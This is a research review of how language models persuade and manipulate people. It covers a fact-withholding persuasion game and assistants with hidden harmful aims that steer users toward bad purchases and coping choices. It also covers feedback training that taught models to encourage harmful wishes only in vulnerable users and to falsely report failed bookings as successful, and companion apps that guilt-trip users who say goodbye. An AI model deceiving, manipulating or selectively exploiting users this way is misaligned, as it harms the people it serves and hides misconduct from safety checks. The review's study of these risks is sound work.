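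In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things. For AI policy, these are the safety and control of language models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target starts out preferring, say, proposal C, and would prefer B if it knew all nine. It will choose A, the persuader's favourite, only if it learns two particular ones of the missing four and doesn't learn the other two.

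In one example, the target likes faster development. The persuader should tell it that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe, but not mention B's advantages. A persuader who tells the target everything loses. Winning therefore requires withholding facts that would lead the target to its best option, although A can still be better for the target than its original choice.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that judged proposals only by the facts it had and the values assigned to it, so flattery and rhetoric didn't work on it. It truthfully answered questions about those facts and values but disclosed nothing unless asked. The persuader could see them in the "revealed" version of the game but had to ask about them in the "hidden" version.

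Moore and colleagues also calculated how often a persuader would win by revealing facts at random. If the persuader picks a fact *n* times, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is:

*P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]*

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts turn up among the seven that remain. Revealing more facts lowers the first chance and raises the second. Their product peaks at about 7.5%, when *n* is six. The researchers used a rounder baseline of 10% for the first experiment.

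OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, played 200 games, and 124 people had played 401 games in an earlier study. The model won 6% of its games when the program's state was hidden and 65% when it was revealed. People won 29% when the state was hidden and 22% when it was revealed.

The conversations help explain the difference. In the hidden version, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about the program's knowledge or values and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. By the formula, revealing five random facts would win about 7% of games, so o3's questions seem to have barely helped. Revealing two or three at random would win only 2% to 5% of games, far fewer than people won.

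o3 could work out which facts to reveal once it had the program's state in front of it, but it was bad at finding that state out. People had the opposite problem, since being shown the state didn't help them at all.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relies on associations between situations and tactics, whereas people can reason about beliefs and values as causes of behaviour. They acknowledge that o3 might instead have trouble planning over many steps, keeping track of what it has learned, or dealing with a partner that never volunteers information. The model that sorted messages into questions and disclosures also made some mistakes, and newer models may not share o3's failure to ask the right questions.

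### The same game with human targets

In the second experiment, human targets replaced the program. The researchers assigned them values and paid a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

| Target | Persuader | State hidden | State revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
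| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Comparing the two columns shows how much it helps a model to know the target's state. This knowledge helped o3 a great deal against the program, but against people with assigned values, its rise from 51% to 66% wasn't statistically significant.

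The rise from 43% to 94% in the third experiment is less reliable than it looks, partly because the 94% is 17 wins in 18 games. Moore and colleagues planned in advance to exclude games in which the target's first choice didn't match their values, because those targets weren't starting from the intended position. Together with unfinished games, these exclusions removed 229 of 413 games in the second experiment and 276 of 422 in the third. When the researchers relaxed the rule, o3's gain from revealed states in the third experiment was no longer significant. The finding that revealed states helped o3 more than they helped people also wasn't significant under the relaxed rule, or after a correction for the number of tests. o3's lead over human persuaders when states were revealed held under both rules.

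In the third experiment, the "revealed" information was survey answers about whether the target wanted each thing to increase or decrease. These answers may not capture what the target would care about in the middle of a conversation.

More surprisingly, o3 persuaded about half of the people with assigned values in the hidden condition, while asking an average of only 0.4 questions per game. It revealed 4.4 facts per game, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won just 2% of those games if the program had heard the same facts and made the choice instead.

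Some of the difference comes from how ties were broken: when two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while a person might do the persuader a favour. People also volunteered what they cared about, so the persuader didn't have to ask. But more information alone can't explain the result, because facts chosen well enough to suit the target would have convinced the program too. o3 must also have changed how people weighed the facts. In one conversation, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

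In the second experiment, human targets made the same choice the program would have made in 61% of games, and in almost all the others their choice was equally good or better by their assigned values. Some of o3's wins therefore left the target better off than the program's choice would have, even though no win led to the target's best option.

A model may persuade people well without reading their emotions. If a stream of plausible arguments persuades half of listeners, a precise reading of their emotions has less to add, as in the earlier invented example, where a plain message made reading unnecessary. So an evaluator can't infer how well a model understands users from how often it persuades them.

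### Personality and demographic profiles

Most studies of personalisation give models facts about a person that rarely change, such as age, politics or personality. Wei and colleagues cite evidence both for and against the idea that this makes models more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) found that messages fitted to a person's personality or values can work better than generic ones. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent.

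But a 2024 study of political microtargeting by Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. A larger 2025 study of conversations by Hackenburg and colleagues also found this. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes the same split in results and notes that the 2024 result comes from single messages rather than conversations.

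These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies make different comparisons. A model may beat a human debater because it argues well, regardless of what it knows about the opponent. A tailored message may also beat a weak generic message but not the best generic one. A fair test would compare a model that has information about the person with the same model using its best generic message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for more systematic tests of personalisation.

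Profiles are also a poor measure of feelings. The anxious user's age and personality are the same on the day her rent is due and the day after she is paid, but her mood will have changed. Persuasion based on her mood could therefore still work where demographic targeting fails, although that failure does show that accurate information about a person can be of little use to a persuader.

Measuring persuasion by people's ratings can give a different result from measuring it by changes in their opinions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes debates between people and a language model in which participants rated replies that used their own stories as the most persuasive. A different tactic, called "source-related inquiry", was the most likely to change their opinions. People may rate a reply highly because it shows attention to them, and then keep their opinion. One participant in the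 virtual-reality study said the chatbot's points were quite valid but their own opinion was too strong to change. The 1.42-point difference in that study is therefore weaker evidence of influence than the shift in opinions, although it is statistically more secure.

Models can also learn to adapt their persuasion without knowing anything about the listener. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to choose among eleven tactics, such as appeals to authority and repetition, when arguing for false claims. No tactic was best for every kind of claim, and learning to fit the tactic to the claim made the models more persuasive. However, the listeners were other language models. An influencer could get the same benefit with every user by choosing tactics to suit the subject of the conversation rather than the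 user's mood.

### When a target's weakness is visible

Reading a person's state may change how a model tries to persuade them, even if it doesn't make the model more persuasive. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* with PersuSafety, a set of simulated conversations in which one language model tries to persuade another. Some of the 572 tasks were harmful, such as running a financial scam, and 100 were ethically neutral.

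GPT-4o usually played the target. The researchers gave it one of five personalities, including an anxious one that was open to urgent offers of a quick solution and a resilient one that resisted pressure. They told the persuader about the target's vulnerabilities in some conversations but not in others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each conversation for 15 unethical tactics, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

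Persuaders that knew a person's vulnerabilities used more of these tactics, even for neutral tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores as a persuader rose from 1.29 to 1.77 for manipulative emotional appeals and from 0.70 to 1.28 for guilt-tripping. The score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 0.47 to 1.07 for manipulative emotional appeals.

The tactics also depended on the target. In harmful tasks, GPT-4o as persuader scored 1.80 on manipulative emotional appeals with emotionally sensitive targets and 1.12 with resilient ones. Nobody had told it to use the targets' vulnerabilities, so it appears to have exploited them on its own.

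That reading calls for some caution. The persuader already had a goal and up to 15 turns to achieve it, so a note about the target's weak points may have worked as a hint to use them. The virtual-reality study had a similar problem because it provided information and instructions together. A control group of persuaders with equally detailed but irrelevant notes about the target would help test this reading.

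It is also unclear whether the targets behaved alike in both conditions. Liu and colleagues say the version without knowledge is the same as their main experiment, which ran without vulnerability profiles. If those targets had no particular weaknesses, the persuaders may have behaved differently partly because the targets did. A score of 1 also means the judge wasn't sure whether the tactic was present, so an average can rise because a tactic became more obvious rather than more common. People who checked the judge's assessments agreed with 92.6% of them, though.

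These results measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity), not how much its messages change people (efficacy). Liu and colleagues also had Claude rate persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and every model did worst with the resilient targets. GPT-4o scored 4.08 with emotionally sensitive targets and 2.76 with resilient ones. But these scores compare types of target, so they don't show whether a model persuades better when it knows about its target. The targets were also models playing people whose profiles described them as easy or hard to influence, so a difference was almost guaranteed.

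Refusals offered limited protection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the harmful tasks, more than any other model, but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. In the loan example, a model might have no reason to refuse, because selling a loan is an ordinary commercial task. Protection would then depend on which tactics the model chooses once it knows the user is anxious, and these older models did badly at that.

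### Separating the reading from everything else

None of these experiments varied how accurately a model read people's emotions, but a fairly simple experiment could. Three versions of a chatbot would have the same instructions to infer the user's state and adapt to it. The first would receive the user's heart-rate and pupil data, the second would receive another person's, and the third would receive none. Participants would also report what they felt during the conversation, so that researchers could check whether the first version read their emotions more accurately.

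Suppose opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 30% of conversations when it had no data on the user's state, 45% when it had someone else's data, and 47% when it had the user's own. Nearly all of the increase would then come from the chatbot having something to react to, and it would persuade almost as well with random data as with accurate data. If the figures were 30%, 30% and 47%, the increase would depend on the data being accurate.

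The experiment would need to be much larger than the one with 24 people. In the earlier invented example, reading people's states perfectly raised an influencer's success rate from 29% to 36%. Researchers would need about 700 separate conversations with each version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. The experiment should also include a version that uses the best generic message available.

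So far, the only direct evidence that reading emotions makes a model more persuasive comes from one small experiment, which changed the emotion reading and the instructions at the same time. Moore and colleagues' results make an effect more plausible, because o3 used an accurate description of its target very effectively when nothing else would work. They also make the effect seem less important in practice, because o3 persuaded many people without that description and hardly asked them anything.

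## Do emotional appeals by a model change what people do?

Language models change political opinions mainly by giving people a lot of information quickly. A model with a hidden aim can also move people toward choices about purchases or personal problems that are bad for them. It isn't clear how much of that harm comes from emotional appeals, because the experiments changed the model's goal and its tactics at the same time.

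### What models do without being asked to persuade

In everyday conversations, models rely on logic and evidence more than people do. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) turned 40 Reddit posts into opening questions about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered simulated users who replied in one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, identified which of 40 persuasion techniques appeared in the models' replies and in 372 popular Reddit comments on the original posts.

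The models appealed to logic in 69% of their replies, and people in 23% of their comments. People appealed more often to negative emotions (by about 10 percentage points) and to the personal experience of non-experts (by about 8 points), and only people made threats.

The models' tactics depended more on the subject of the conversation than on the user's manner. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% of replies overall. The models also gave more encouragement and affirmation to users who vented, but still used logic most often with them. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that appealed to logic rose to 77%, and the share that invited the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%.

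The main limitation of these counts is that they show how often the techniques appeared, but not whether the techniques changed anyone's mind. The definition of a technique seems to cover almost any helpful answer, since 99.96% of model replies contained at least one. For example, a reasoned explanation of how inflation works counts as an "appeal to logic". Reddit comments are also single remarks rather than turns in a conversation, which may explain part of their difference from model replies.

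An argument can also be logical and emotional at once. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models reply to posts on a forum where people invite others to change their views. Nearly all the replies expressed trust in the person who wrote the post, often opening with a phrase like the paper's title. Human comments that had changed a poster's view rarely did this. Crowdworkers nevertheless judged the models' replies more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases. They were guessing how someone else would react, so this is weak evidence of persuasion. It does show that a model can combine an argument with sympathy, and that readers seem to like the result.

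### Political opinions

The best evidence on political persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, on politics and charitable giving, included 6,923 people who were targets of persuasion. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

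The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, in points on that scale, and how much further AI moved them. The last row comes from a second experiment.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

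The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, and most had spent about a day preparing. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their results were about one point better after the coaching, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

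Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. This is probably right, but the restriction changed more than the number of facts. A 294-word reply also has more room for sympathy, and people may lose interest while they wait a minute and a half for an answer. The coached debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation than before and were hardly more persuasive, although the increase was fewer than two claims.

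The experiment also can't show how well an emotional approach would have worked, because the researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information. They chose this strategy because it had worked best in Hackenburg's 2025 *Science* study of political conversations. In that study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. So persuading people with information isn't necessarily honest, and a listener who gets a dozen claims in 14 minutes can't check many of them.

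Other evidence suggests that emotion adds little to arguments about policy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites two studies in which emotional messages from models seemed less persuasive than logical ones. In its own experiment, 320 people used an AI's predictions to help them judge things like whether a student would pass a course. Some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The accuracy of their decisions didn't differ significantly between the styles, even though the extreme one used exaggerated and manipulative language. The participants had no personal reason to care whether the student passed.

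*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven older studies with 17,422 participants and found that models and people were about equally persuasive on average. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This is compatible with the debating results, because the literature search ended in May 2025 and some of the models were as old as GPT-3. Seven of the twelve comparisons also used a single written message, which gives a model no chance to answer objections with more facts.

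The meta-analysis reports that people's messages in these studies were usually more vivid and personal, and the models' more analytical. It suggests that models may therefore do worse where empathy or authentic storytelling matters, but none of its statistical comparisons tested this. If the suggestion were right, we would expect models to do worse against people on health than on politics, since health is the more personal subject. One analysis found the opposite, but it estimated six numbers from only twelve results, so it is weak evidence.

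### Real money for charity

In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children, instead of opinions on a questionnaire, which people can change without giving anything up. They compared the AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, whom they paid £140 an hour. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers, a lead of 14.7 percentage points of the bonus.

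The AI's charity appeal relied on facts about what a gift achieves, rather than the emotional persuasion traditionally used in such appeals. This is good evidence that information can change what people do as well as what they say they think.

It is weaker evidence that feelings played no part. If an assistant tells a donor that a small gift can treat a sick child, it is stating a fact, but the fact may persuade by arousing compassion. The canvassers also communicated in writing, so they could not use their voices and faces, the usual means of conveying emotion. And giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than taking out a loan.

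### Harmful advice in private matters

In the harmful cases, the model hides its aim from a person who has asked for help. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version was instructed to benefit the user. The manipulative version had a hidden aim of steering the user toward a particular bad option. It would score 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 if the user chose another bad option and none if the user chose the best one. The third version had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and urgency.

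Participants considered either purchases or emotional problems. The purchases were a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a website for buying clothes. The bad options included a suspiciously cheap product available only by pre-order and one with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. The emotional problems were low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The bad options for these were avoiding the problem, venting without trying to solve it and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to the assistant for at least ten turns.

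| Version of the assistant | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative with listed tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral version's effect on purchases, so the size of the effect there is a little uncertain, but it is large either way. The manipulative versions also made people much less likely to switch to the best option. Among people choosing purchases, 32% switched to it with the neutral version and about 5% with either manipulative one.

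Manipulation raised the risk of harmful choices by similar amounts in financial and emotional decisions. Compared with the neutral version, the manipulative version without the list raised harmful switching by about 33 percentage points for purchases (27 with the abstract's figures) and 30 for emotional problems. Sabour and colleagues describe people as more susceptible in financial decisions because harmful switches across all three versions were more common for purchases (49% against 32%). But that comparison includes the neutral version, where harmful switches were also more common for purchases.

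### Whether psychological tactics added anything

Adding a list of tactics to the assistant's hidden aim didn't make people more likely to choose a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to manipulate people this way, without special expertise.

The second conclusion seems right for operators, since the experiment shows that they don't need to name the tactics. But the version without the list had more than a goal. It was also instructed to work out the user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, and to consider the vulnerabilities that came with their personality. The list probably taught GPT-4o little anyway, because it had already learned from its training text how people flatter and pressure one another. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model could do equally well without paying attention to feelings.

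The researchers classified the replies of the version with the list by tactic. For emotional problems, 46% of its replies tried to make the person feel good and 5% used guilt. For purchases, 30% tried to make the person feel good, 23% diverted attention and 16% offered justifications. Urgency appeared in 3% of the replies about purchases and almost none of those about emotional problems.

If other models behave similarly, the anxious user is more likely to get reassurance and praise than a warning that the loan offer ends tonight. Pleasant manipulation is also hard to notice. Between 76% and 87% of the people who used a manipulative version described it as helpful. Fewer than 10% mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the topic was an emotional problem. When it was a purchase, 13% did so if the assistant had no list of tactics and 29% if it had one, so the list may have made the assistant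 seem more suspicious without making it more effective.

These percentages don't show which tactics worked. The assistant chose its tactics as the conversation went on, and it may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. Guilt would then look ineffective even if it helped. To measure the effect of guilt, researchers would have to randomize when the assistant used it.

Each participant in this experiment took the role of a person with a prewritten problem, so here too nobody bought anything or quarrelled with a real friend. People may follow advice more readily when the problem isn't theirs, which would exaggerate the effect. But the researchers also excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to exploit.

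### Changes of belief in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) used questions closer to people's lives. Its 1,035 British and American participants each picked a realistic request for advice, on subjects such as money, health or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a statement related to the model's hidden aim.

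Some of these aims were harmful, such as making users depend on the assistant or spend more money. Others were their helpful counterparts, such as encouraging users to seek support from people they know. Two control groups talked to a model with no hidden aim.

| Model's aim | Average change toward the aim |
|---|---|
| Harmful, without the user's profile | +9.7 |
| Harmful, with the user's profile | +10.4 |
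| Helpful, without the user's profile | −2.8 |
| Helpful, with the user's profile | −0.4 |

The profiles made no significant difference, in line with the mixed results on personalisation described earlier. With all four groups combined, people moved 5.8 points toward the model's aim, compared with 1.4 points in the control groups, a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations. The effect was larger for harmful aims than for helpful ones. When the aim was harmful, people moved about 9 points further than the controls, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

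Shen and colleagues infer that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. They also point out that many people may already have agreed with the helpful statements, which left the model little room to change their views. Someone who already believes that friends are a good source of support can't become much more convinced of it. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are especially good at harmful persuasion. A fairer comparison would match people on how strongly they believed each statement at the start.

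The study's instructions also drew tactics at random from a list that mixed emotional ones, such as fear, guilt, flattery and hope, with appeals to authority, popularity and default choices. The 10-point change is therefore the effect of pursuing a hidden aim with all these tactics. Random selection is still useful because it prevents the assistant from using guilt mainly on the most stubborn users. With enough conversations, researchers could compare those that got mostly emotional tactics with those that got mostly others.

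Participants reported their beliefs just after a single conversation. Believing that an assistant is a good substitute for friends could lead someone to stop calling them, but nobody checked whether behavior changed. A replication with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash found that beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, as they had with GPT-4o. That average includes movement in either direction, from conversations with and without a hidden aim, so it is weak evidence that Gemini is as good as GPT-4o at steering people.

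### Why feelings may matter more in private decisions

These results fit together fairly well if facts persuade best when they support what the persuader wants. The debaters' policies had respectable arguments behind them, and the charity does real good. But an accurate account of a bad loan gives people a reason not to take it. A model with a harmful aim has to mislead people about the facts, select the convenient ones, or influence people in some other way, such as through emotional appeals. We can't infer from the success of facts in politics how well emotional appeals would work in their place.

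However, a model can do much to persuade people by choosing which facts to present, and may not need to appeal to their emotions. In the persuasion game described earlier, o3 won by withholding the facts that favoured other proposals. Much of the manipulative assistant's behaviour with purchases was also diversion and justification, which require no emotional skill.

The model also has less information about private decisions than about political ones. It probably has more information about immigration policy than the user does, so it can keep supplying new facts. It has very little information about the anxious user's quarrel with her friend beyond what she tells it, so it can mostly influence how she feels about the facts she already has. People may also be more confident in their own judgement about private decisions. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment kept the best option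 they had started with in 30% of the emotional cases and 13% of the financial ones.

The effect of an emotional appeal needs to last longer for some purposes than for others. A political campaign gains little from a change of opinion that fades before election day, but a lender needs the user to feel relieved or frightened only until she signs the loan. She still owes the money after the feeling has gone. Emotional appeals that look weak in a survey a month later could therefore still be very profitable.

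The last difference is that political persuasion has opponents, who have a reason to speak up if a model exaggerates the benefits of a policy. Nobody else is present when a lonely user asks an assistant whether to see her friends, and if it persuades her to rely on it instead, she sees less of the people most likely to object. Studies of single conversations with strangers can't measure this effect, because it would build up over months.

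These are reasons to expect emotional appeals to matter more in private decisions, but the experiments don't yet confirm this. The donation result points the other way, since people gave up real money in response to facts. A direct test would give three assistants the same hidden aim, such as selling bad loans, and let one use only factual arguments, one only emotional appeals and one both. Their replies should be equally long, because length mattered so much in the comparison with debaters. If the facts-only assistant sold as many bad loans as the one using both, adding emotional appeals would not have increased sales.

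## Can training make a model exploit feelings without being told to?

In simulations where other models play the users, training can teach a language model to exploit vulnerable users without anyone asking it to. This can happen when training rewards something that manipulation can produce, such as approval, and the model can recognise which users can be manipulated. Researchers rely on simulations because the same experiment on real users would be expensive and ethically doubtful. Companion apps put emotional pressure on people who try to leave, but outsiders can't tell whether training or the makers' instructions cause it.

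### How a reward for approval can lead to exploitation

After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer usually trains it further on feedback. In reinforcement learning, a person or program scores the model's replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies have often paid people to score replies, but they can also use signs that their own users are satisfied, such as a thumbs-up, a return visit or a purchase. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this feedback is free and suits the companies' commercial interests.

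A model can start to exploit feelings through chance variation between its replies. An assistant that answers questions about loans may occasionally tell a worried user that she deserves some peace of mind and should just sign. Most people dislike this reply because they wanted to know the interest rate, but a few are so relieved that they give it a thumbs-up. Training on these ratings then makes the reply more likely in conversations that resemble theirs. If these users also write in a recognisable way, such as mentioning that they have nobody else to ask, the model can learn to give the reply only to people who write like that, even without a concept of manipulation.

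As an invented example, suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are vulnerable in this way. The table shows how often each group approves of the assistant's replies.

| What the assistant does | 980 ordinary users | 20 vulnerable users | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Manipulates everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

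Manipulating everyone would sharply lower the assistant's ratings. Manipulating only the vulnerable users raises approval by 1.2 percentage points over honesty, and training reinforces any improvement the model comes across. The same calculation applies if the reward is return visits or sales.

The assistant is still honest in 98% of conversations. If the developer's automatic checker catches every manipulative reply but also wrongly flags 3% of honest ones, the share of flagged replies rises from 3% to about 5%. The developer could easily dismiss that increase as noise. A safety test whose questions contain no signs of vulnerability would find no manipulation.

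Targeting vulnerable users increases the assistant's approval only if it can reliably distinguish them from ordinary users. It gains 60 points of approval when it manipulates a vulnerable user and loses 50 when it manipulates an ordinary one by mistake, and ordinary users are 49 times as common. If it recognises 90% of the vulnerable users, it gains approval overall only if it misidentifies fewer than about 2% of the ordinary ones. A model that reads people badly would get more approval by being honest with everyone, so better emotion reading could be what causes training to reward exploitation.

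The example assumes that some people reward manipulation, and *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. In the study, 34 participants saw pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Most resisted manipulation they recognised as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it when it felt comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants also often missed flattery and politeness used as tactics, because chatbots normally behave like that. The study is too small to show how common such users are, but 2% of users was enough in the invented example.

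### An experiment with simulated users

In an early demonstration of the whole process, Williams and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained for safety, talk to simulated users in four kinds of conversation. Other language models judged how satisfied each user was. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations that users liked or disliked most, then started the next round with the updated model.

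In the therapy conversations, simulated users said they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of replies that supported it. In other conversations, a booking tool failed and users disliked being told. At first, all the users' feedback rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It had found these replies through random variation, even though they contradicted its safety training.

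The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a background for each user, implying that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the rest appropriate advice. In one comparison, the trained assistant treated two users differently even though their descriptions were nearly identical apart from these traits.

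The result held even when the backgrounds didn't reveal that the vulnerable users were gullible. The model apparently needs only some detail that reliably separates users who reward manipulation from those who don't, and a worried tone could work as well as a character trait. However, the simulated backgrounds stated the relevant details explicitly, which made the users much easier to tell apart than most real people. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model exploit information about a user, but not whether a model could infer that information accurately enough from ordinary messages.

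It also suggests that feedback from users is riskier than feedback from paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will score its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. When users give the feedback, the conversation contains information about them, so the model can learn which tricks work on which users.

Looking for bad intentions in a model's reasoning may not help much. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, though it was often openly willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

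### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues tried adding standard safety examples to each round of training. This barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did make the model look safer, because it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

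The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful replies, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

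The public tests often missed the problem even without these remedies. When only 2% of users in the therapy conversations were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. A judge model could recognise harmful replies in the therapy and political conversations when it saw the training conversations, but it often missed the subtler ones about bookings and advice.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. They included users who reward bad advice, so the results can't show how common such people are in reality. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones was too unstable to be informative. The effect doesn't seem to be limited to one model, because harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues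 also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which models trained on feedback from real people learned to convince them that wrong answers were right.

A similar but milder problem later occurred in a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI later listed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. This shows that user feedback can contribute to excessive agreement in a real product, but it isn't evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

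### Rewarding changes of opinion

A model that can learn to flatter from approval might also learn to persuade if it is rewarded for changing people's minds. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues tested this in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), using texts on ten political issues and 835 American participants. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that refused fewer requests than usual and trained it on conspiracy websites, which removed its remaining reluctance to write persuasively. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had changed readers' opinions more.

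Imitating persuasive arguments increased the average change in opinion by 73%, from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale. The last stage added very little, raising it from 0.178 to 0.185. Neutral texts moved opinions by 0.06, and GPT-4's texts moved them no further, even though GPT-4 had instructions to persuade and a profile of each reader.

The last stage provides only weak evidence that rewarding influence does little. It used arguments from the same collection that the model had already learned to imitate. The model also never tested new arguments on people, whereas Williams and colleagues' assistant received feedback on its own latest replies in every round. With about 175 people in each group, the study could also have failed to detect an increase of up to a third in the model's effect from the last stage.

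The experiment is also very different from emotional exploitation. The researchers deliberately trained the model to persuade, and readers saw fixed texts on questions such as whether to keep the penny. It does show that a fairly inexpensive training method can make a small model more persuasive.

### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Most make money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so their developers have a reason to keep users talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye.

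Users say goodbye fairly often, which signals to the app that they are about to leave. In three sets of conversations with other chatbots, between 12% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share was more than half among some of the longest conversations.

The researchers sent 1,200 farewells to six popular apps, 200 to each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers' program then sent a prewritten goodbye, although they call these "real farewells" in the abstract. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

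The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned, hinting that the user would miss out on something, and describing the chatbot physically holding the user back.

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

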